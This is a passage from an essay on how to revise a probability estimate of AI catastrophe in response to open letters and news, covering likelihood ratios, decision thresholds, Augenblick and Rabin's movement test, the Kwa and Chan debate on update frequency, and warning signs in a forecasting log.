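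The models tended to revise their estimates too little, or inconsistently. When they gave probabilities before and after the news, the best of them matched the human direction (up, down or no real change) in 35% of cases, little better than guessing among the three. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the best result rose to 49%. The two larger reasoning models did worse with the full sequence of news than with only the latest item, so pasting a quarter's headlines into one prompt may make the estimate worse.

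These results are weak evidence about the best current systems, because all six models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). The human forecasts were also only a stand-in for the correct change. Still, as a precaution, an assessor can ask a model for the likelihood of the signal in each kind of world and do the multiplication herself.

### When a change is too small to matter

A signal can be too small to publish, record or act on, and the assessor should decide each separately.

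If she publishes whole percentages, the letter raises her published estimate from 10% to 12%, and a further signal with a ratio of 1.02 leaves it unchanged. This is fine as long as she keeps an unrounded number for herself. Fifty independent signals with a ratio of 1.02 should raise a 10% estimate to 23%. If she rounded after each one, her estimate would stay at 10%, because a single such signal raises it only to 10.2%.

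But she can't write a separate entry for every headline. A reasonable rule is to give a signal its own line if its ratio is above about 1.05 or below about 0.95, and to list smaller ones for the next review, when she can estimate their combined effect. The exact cut-off hardly matters, but it has to be about the same for good news and bad, or the ledger will drift in one direction.

Doubt about her starting point isn't a reason to ignore a small signal. If she might equally have started at 8% or 12%, the letter would raise her estimate to 9.4% or 14.1% respectively. In either case, her odds go up by a fifth.

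People also make small changes for worse reasons. Atanasov and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Robert Fildes and others of experts who adjusted a statistical model's forecasts. Large adjustments improved the forecasts, but small ones made the forecasts worse, perhaps because the experts made small adjustments partly to show that they were paying attention. Someone whose job is to comment on AI risk faces the same temptation whenever a new letter comes out.

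A revision affects a decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold at which the decision would change. Suppose the assessor would pay for some precaution only if she thought the risk was above 15%. (This threshold is invented, and a real one would come from comparing the precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent.) Going from 10% to 11.8% would not change her decision. Odds of 15 to 85 are 1.59 times odds of 10 to 90, so she would need three independent letters, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, to cross the threshold. Until the evidence in her ledger gets close to that, it doesn't matter for this decision whether the latest letter deserves 1.1 or 1.2.

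If the threshold is 11%, the size of the ratio is worth arguing about, because a ratio of 1.1 leaves her at 10.9% and a ratio of 1.2 takes her over the threshold. When her estimate is near the threshold, she also risks changing her mind with every headline. If starting and stopping the precaution are both expensive, she could start it at 12% and stop it only below 9%.

Some decisions have no threshold. A foundation that spent money in proportion to the risk would increase its budget by about 18% after the letter, which is a lot of money if the budget is large. Most individual readers have no such decision, and they may already spend too much time on weak signals. In a separate part of the card experiment, participants could pay for signals, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

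### Whether the number deserves the adjustment

Critics such as the Cosmos Institute doubt that a single number for AI risk is worth having when there is no record to check it against. If they are right, adjusting the number by a point or two makes little sense.

The estimates partly support this view. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' odds still differed more than 200-fold, and changing the format of a question once made people's answers almost a million times smaller. If someone's 10% could as easily have been 1%, moving it to 11.8% seems far too precise.

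One reply is that people can have better grounds for changing an estimate by a certain amount than for the estimate itself. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high can still show that its owner has gained a kilo. Similarly, people whose estimates are 1% and 50% can agree that a letter raises the odds by a fifth, even if they never agree on what the odds are.

The critics can answer that the ratio has no better basis than the estimate. The 60% and 50% in the running example also have no track record behind them, and someone who can't describe a world in which AI is safe can't say how many letters people there would write. This problem is serious and only partly solvable. The assessor can test her overall 51% chance of seeing a letter by making similar forecasts about other letters and counting how many appear, but she can't test the separate figures for dangerous and safe worlds, because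 she sees only one world.

An upper limit on the ratio is more reliable than an exact estimate of it. If a letter had at least a 50% chance of appearing in a safe world, its ratio can't be above 2. She can therefore be much more confident that the letter doesn't justify raising her estimate from 10% to 30% than that it justifies raising it to exactly 11.8%.

People who defend the numbers also argue that decisions require them. Anyone who divides money between AI safety and preventing pandemics has taken some view of how large each risk is, even if they refuse to state it. But this argument applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. A regulator deciding whether a company has tested a model properly can look at the tests, and a probability of doom would add very little. Dividing money between causes may only require knowing whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%.

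The critics are right that announcing a move from 10% to 12% can mislead people, particularly if they don't know how easily the original estimate could have been different. Their case against keeping private records of likelihood ratios is weaker, because those records also protect an assessor from making large changes that the evidence doesn't support. In public, she could say that her estimate is "around 10%, and the odds are up by about a fifth since January". Giving the change in odds is also clearer than giving it in percentage points, since going from 10% to 11% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.11, while going from 1% to 2% takes 2.02, which is more than any of the letters discussed here could justify.

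## Checking a record of revisions for over- and under-reaction

A forecaster who estimates the chance of rain each day soon finds out whether she gives dark clouds too much weight. Someone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 could revise her number for decades without getting similar feedback, and even the final outcome would tell her little because it is a single case. A catastrophe might leave nobody alive to score the estimates. If none happens, a person who said 1% will score better than a person who said 10%, even if 10% was the reasonable estimate at the time.

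Betting markets can't supply the right answer either. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, points out that nobody can collect winnings on human extinction, so traders have a reason to bet against it whatever they believe. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, the pseudonymous Scrooge McDuck considers Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and thinks its prices on questions such as whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2040 behave more like opinion polls. Even betting against extinction is unattractive, because it ties up the stake for years when the stake could earn more elsewhere.

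An assessor can still check the changes in her estimate. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using people's patterns of revision as an early sign of skill on questions that nobody can settle for a long time, such as the effects of a disruptive technology. But their evidence comes from questions that were settled much sooner. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a stricter check that follows from probability theory and doesn't require knowing the right estimate.

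### Movement and uncertainty

The test compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero once the forecaster is certain either way. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a consistent forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a forecaster who makes many revisions should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

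The proof is short. Suppose a forecaster's probability is p now and q after the next signal. Her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so q − p averages zero. She already knows 1 − 2p, so the whole expression averages zero too. The same is true of every later signal, and therefore of the total.

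The expected letter from earlier, with its invented chances of 90% if the risk is real and 75% if it is not, shows how this works for an assessor at 10%:

| | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter appears, estimate 11.8% | 76.5% | 0.0003 | −0.0138 |
| No letter, estimate 4.3% | 23.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0493 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

If the letter appears, her uncertainty rises, because 11.8% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The two columns differ whether or not the letter appears, but they match on average.

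If she will eventually learn the answer, her uncertainty will end at zero, so her total expected movement equals her starting uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Someone estimating the chance that both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 0.1875.

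If an assessor starts at 10%, the squared changes in her estimate should therefore add up to an expected 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, over its lifetime. Suppose she moves it by two points every week for a year, from 10% to 12% and back. Each change adds 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, so 52 of them add 0.0208. That is 23% of the expected lifetime total, though her estimate has ended where it began. If the estimate covers fifty years and she expects the evidence to arrive evenly, she has used up more than eleven years' share of that total in one year.

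Because the test squares each change, one change of ten points adds as much movement as 25 changes of two points. Most of the expected movement may also come when she learns the outcome. If she stayed at 10% until then, her movement would be 0.01 if there was no catastrophe and 0.81 if there was one, which again averages 0.09.

### What a single record can prove

The weekly swings would be only weak evidence of over-reaction by this test, even though they look bad. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single record would be suspicious. Because movement can't be negative, a consistent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of reaching a total of 1.8. A higher chance would push her average total movement above 0.09. A more careful argument lowers the cut-off to 1.64, which the assessor would take 79 years to reach at 0.0208 a year.

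A more obvious fault is that anyone who has watched a few of her swings can predict the next one. If she is at 12% today and knows that she will be at 10% next week, she should be at 10% now. Irregular changes of two points could have the same total movement and be reasonable. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a simpler test, checking whether each change tends to reverse the one before, is probably better at catching people who overreact and soon correct themselves.

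For low estimates, the result also depends heavily on whether the estimate happened to rise or fall. When an estimate goes from p to q, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by (1 − 2p)(q − p), which at a starting estimate of 10% is 0.8 times any rise. If an assessor goes from 10% to 20% because of excellent evidence, her movement is 0.01 and her uncertainty increases by 0.07, so she looks like an overreactor. If she had fallen to 5% for equally good reasons, she would look like an underreactor. These effects cancel out over many questions, but she has only one estimate of AI risk.

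The main version of the test therefore pools changes from many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend, based on simulations, using it only when the total movement is at least 3. That would take about 34 settled questions that each started at 10%, or twelve that started at 50%. An assessor could collect that many by forecasting questions that will be settled within a year, such as those about benchmark results, company policies and new laws, and could also score those forecasts for accuracy.

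Some evidence suggests that people who over- or under-react on one question tend to do the same on others. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. All the questions were about geopolitics, so it is still an assumption that someone who overreacts to election news also overreacts to open letters.

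A forecaster's estimates can move too much because she gives new evidence too much weight, or because she gives her previous estimate too little, which amounts to forgetting some of the evidence behind it. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who gave each new signal 1.25 times its proper weight moved 27% too much, while people who gave their previous estimate three-quarters of its proper weight moved 144% too much. An assessor who reads each new letter and decides from scratch how worried she is could easily give her previous estimate too little weight. Estimates can also move too little, either because the forecaster underreacts to new evidence or because she reads it as support for an opinion she already holds.

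Random variation in the number also adds movement. Suppose the estimate she writes down each week varies around her considered view with a standard deviation of two points, because of her mood or what she read that morning. If these errors are independent, each change adds twice their variance, or 0.0008, on average. Over a year with no news, that comes to about 0.042, nearly half her lifetime budget. A ledger prevents most of this, because each entry starts from the previous total.

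Someone can pass the test and still have poor judgement. A person who ignores every open letter can pass, because her estimates look the same as those of a consistent person who never heard about the letters. Someone who reasons consistently from a mistaken picture of how AI works can also pass. Nor can a single record prove that someone moves her estimates too little. If a question has a deadline, a forecaster might be right to lower her estimate by a tiny amount each month for decades, with almost no total movement.

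### How often an estimate should move by a point

The same mathematics can suggest that people revise their estimates too rarely. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a short LessWrong post, considers someone who starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, with equal probability, until reaching zero or 100%. The starting uncertainty is 0.25 and each step adds 0.0001 of movement, so reaching either end takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five steps a week.

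Kwa doesn't think real estimates should change quite so often, because some evidence arrives in large pieces and many people start below 50%. But he thinks an ideal market price for AI doom would move by at least a point in perhaps half of all weeks. He is describing how the record of a well-calibrated person who follows AI closely would look, and he later added that he wasn't telling people to try to revise their estimates more often.

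Lawrence Chan replied that the result depends on the assumption of small, even steps. If the steps were ten points instead of one, going from 50% to certainty would take only 25 of them on average. Chan also gave an extreme case in which someone's 50% comes from a danger that is spread evenly over the next ten years and then disappears. In a typical week, nothing happens and the estimate falls by about a tenth of a point. It changes by more than a point only if the catastrophe happens.

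The average number of steps can mislead too, especially for people with low estimates. Someone who starts at 1% needs 99 one-point steps on average, but Chan notes that this person has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step. A few very long paths raise the average. From 10%, the average is 900 steps, although roughly half of all paths would end within about 220.

Other commenters asked why beliefs about a complicated world should resemble a random walk. One expected most long-range estimates to fall steadily as the deadline approached, with occasional large rises when people learned something alarming. That commenter also thought that much of the probability comes from possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and that people can't revise their estimates for those until someone does.

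Kwa answered that small changes can be common even if the large ones matter a lot. The S&P 500 share index often moves by 1% in a week but moves by 10% only a couple of times a decade. He guessed that its typical weekly move is well over half what it would be if its movement were spread evenly across weeks. Evidence about AI may arrive similarly. A reply elsewhere in the discussion describes how a single new model could produce news for a year, first from its benchmark results and then as the public tries it, developers build tools around it and safety researchers study it.

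After talking it over, Kwa and Chan published a joint position that some reasonable models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. Frequent changes remain likely even with some ten-point jumps, as long as those jumps account for less than half of the total variance. They thought Chan's extreme case, in which no evidence arrives until the end, would almost never apply to a sufficiently smart person. Kwa thought people can reasonably make many small changes to their estimates about AI. Chan was unsure whether most people should, but found it plausible for those who learn a lot about AI in an average week.

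They also advised against trying to make a one-point change every week. They considered concentrating on individual news articles a poor way to forecast, and thought people do better by thinking about the question itself. They added that people often revise in larger steps, partly because they only occasionally work out a new number.

How often an assessor should expect to revise her estimate depends heavily on the time scale. At 10%, with one-point steps and evenly spread evidence, 900 steps over ten years would mean between one and two a week. Over fifty years they would mean about one every three weeks, and fewer in the early years if she expects most of the evidence to come once much more advanced systems exist. An assessor whose estimate runs to 2070 therefore has no reason to worry about a month without revisions. The argument also doesn't show that any particular letter deserves a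 one-point revision, since it counts all the evidence that arrives in a week.

The arithmetic can also show that someone revises too much. A commenter on Kwa's post noticed that his estimate moved by five points every one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, he could expect about 100 such changes in all, or ten a year if he would know the answer in ten years. He concluded that he was changing his mind too often.

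### Public forecasts around the letters

Most public estimates of AI risk are single numbers from an interview or a post, so they can't show how anyone's estimate changed. To see whether a letter changed someone's mind, we need the same person's answer to the same question shortly before and after the letter appeared.

The adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues comes fairly close to providing such a record for the letters of 2023. Its first estimates already reflected the pause letter, and its last came around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement. If each group's median were one person's estimate, the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% would use about 1% of a lifetime budget for revisions. The sceptics' small rise multiplied their odds by 1.2 but would use almost none of the budget, because the test gives very little weight to changes at very low probabilities.

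The participant who moved much further went from 60% to 30% as governments and leading figures in AI began to take the risk seriously. That single change has a movement of 0.09, or 38% of the lifetime budget of someone who starts at 60%. It might have been justified, but the project recorded no later estimates, so we can't tell whether the participant moved back once the excitement had passed.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have a longer public record. The Metaculus community's forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, appear to have moved earlier most sharply in early 2022, around the time several impressive models came out. By the end of October 2022, the community gave a weak form of AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 and a stronger form an even chance by 2040. The sharpest shift came a year before the pause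 letter, so it can't have been a response to the letters, though a smaller reaction in 2023 could be hard to distinguish from the later drift.

The later letters are harder to study. AI Impacts' most recent survey answers date from December 2024, before both the superintelligence statement of October 2025 and "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Cybernews polled researchers in October 2026, after both, but asked how fast AI should develop, not how likely a catastrophe was. Neither the survey nor the poll can show whether the letters changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

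Even a daily record would leave doubt about what caused a revision, because letters tend to appear close to other events that could explain it. OpenAI released GPT-4 about a week before the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's statement came a few weeks after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and "Pacing the Frontier" came out days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. News of a letter can also get out early. Word of the Center for AI Safety's statement reached Manifold more than a week before publication, so some people may have already adjusted their estimates when it came out.

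Suppose someone's estimate of AI risk rose from 10% in early March 2023 to 13% a month later, which multiplied her odds by about 1.34. She might have given GPT-4 a likelihood ratio of 1.28 and the open letter 1.05, or GPT-4 1.12 and the letter 1.2. Both pairs produce the same change. An outsider can't tell from the two estimates which signal moved her more, but she could if she had made a separate entry for each.

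### Why a shift in a median date is not movement

Forecasters often report the year by which they give AGI an even chance of arriving. The test can't use the size of a change in that year, such as the five years between 2040 and 2035. It works for probabilities because they always lie between zero and one, which fixes how much anyone can expect them to change.

Dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a forecaster reports only the expected value of some quantity, such as a date or a price, any sequence of reports could be likely for a consistent forecaster. His expected value could jump back and forth a hundred times without any mistake if he also allowed for small chances of enormous values. To test him, we would need to know how widely he thought the outcomes might vary, because the movement in a consistent forecaster's expected values equals, on average, the fall in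 variance.

Medians don't follow even that rule, because a consistent forecaster's median can change predictably. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. Their median is always about 13.5 years away, so the median date moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI.

A median date can also exaggerate a small change. If a forecaster gives AGI a 49% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2050, his median is 2050. Raising the first figure by one point moves the median to 2035, fifteen years earlier. To apply the test, he should record the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035, and track how it changes.

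### Warning signs in a log

An assessor can look through her own log for these patterns:

- Her changes usually reverse within a few weeks. She is probably reacting to publicity, or her number varies with her mood.
- Across many settled questions, her movement is well above the fall in her uncertainty. She is giving new evidence too much weight or forgetting the evidence behind her earlier estimates.
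- Across many settled questions, her movement is well below the fall in her uncertainty. She is reacting too little, or reading new evidence as support for what she already thinks.
- Long gaps are followed by large jumps. Less accurate forecasters in Atanasov and colleagues' tournament often revised this way, although one strong piece of evidence can justify a jump.
- She enters the same number at every review. She may be attached to it, unless very little has happened.
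- Nearly all her changes are about the same size. She is probably not distinguishing strong signals from weak ones.
- The log contains letters and incidents but no quiet months or good news. Her estimate will drift upward whatever the facts are.
- Her largest changes come just after people she respects have changed their minds. She may be counting evidence that she had already taken into account.
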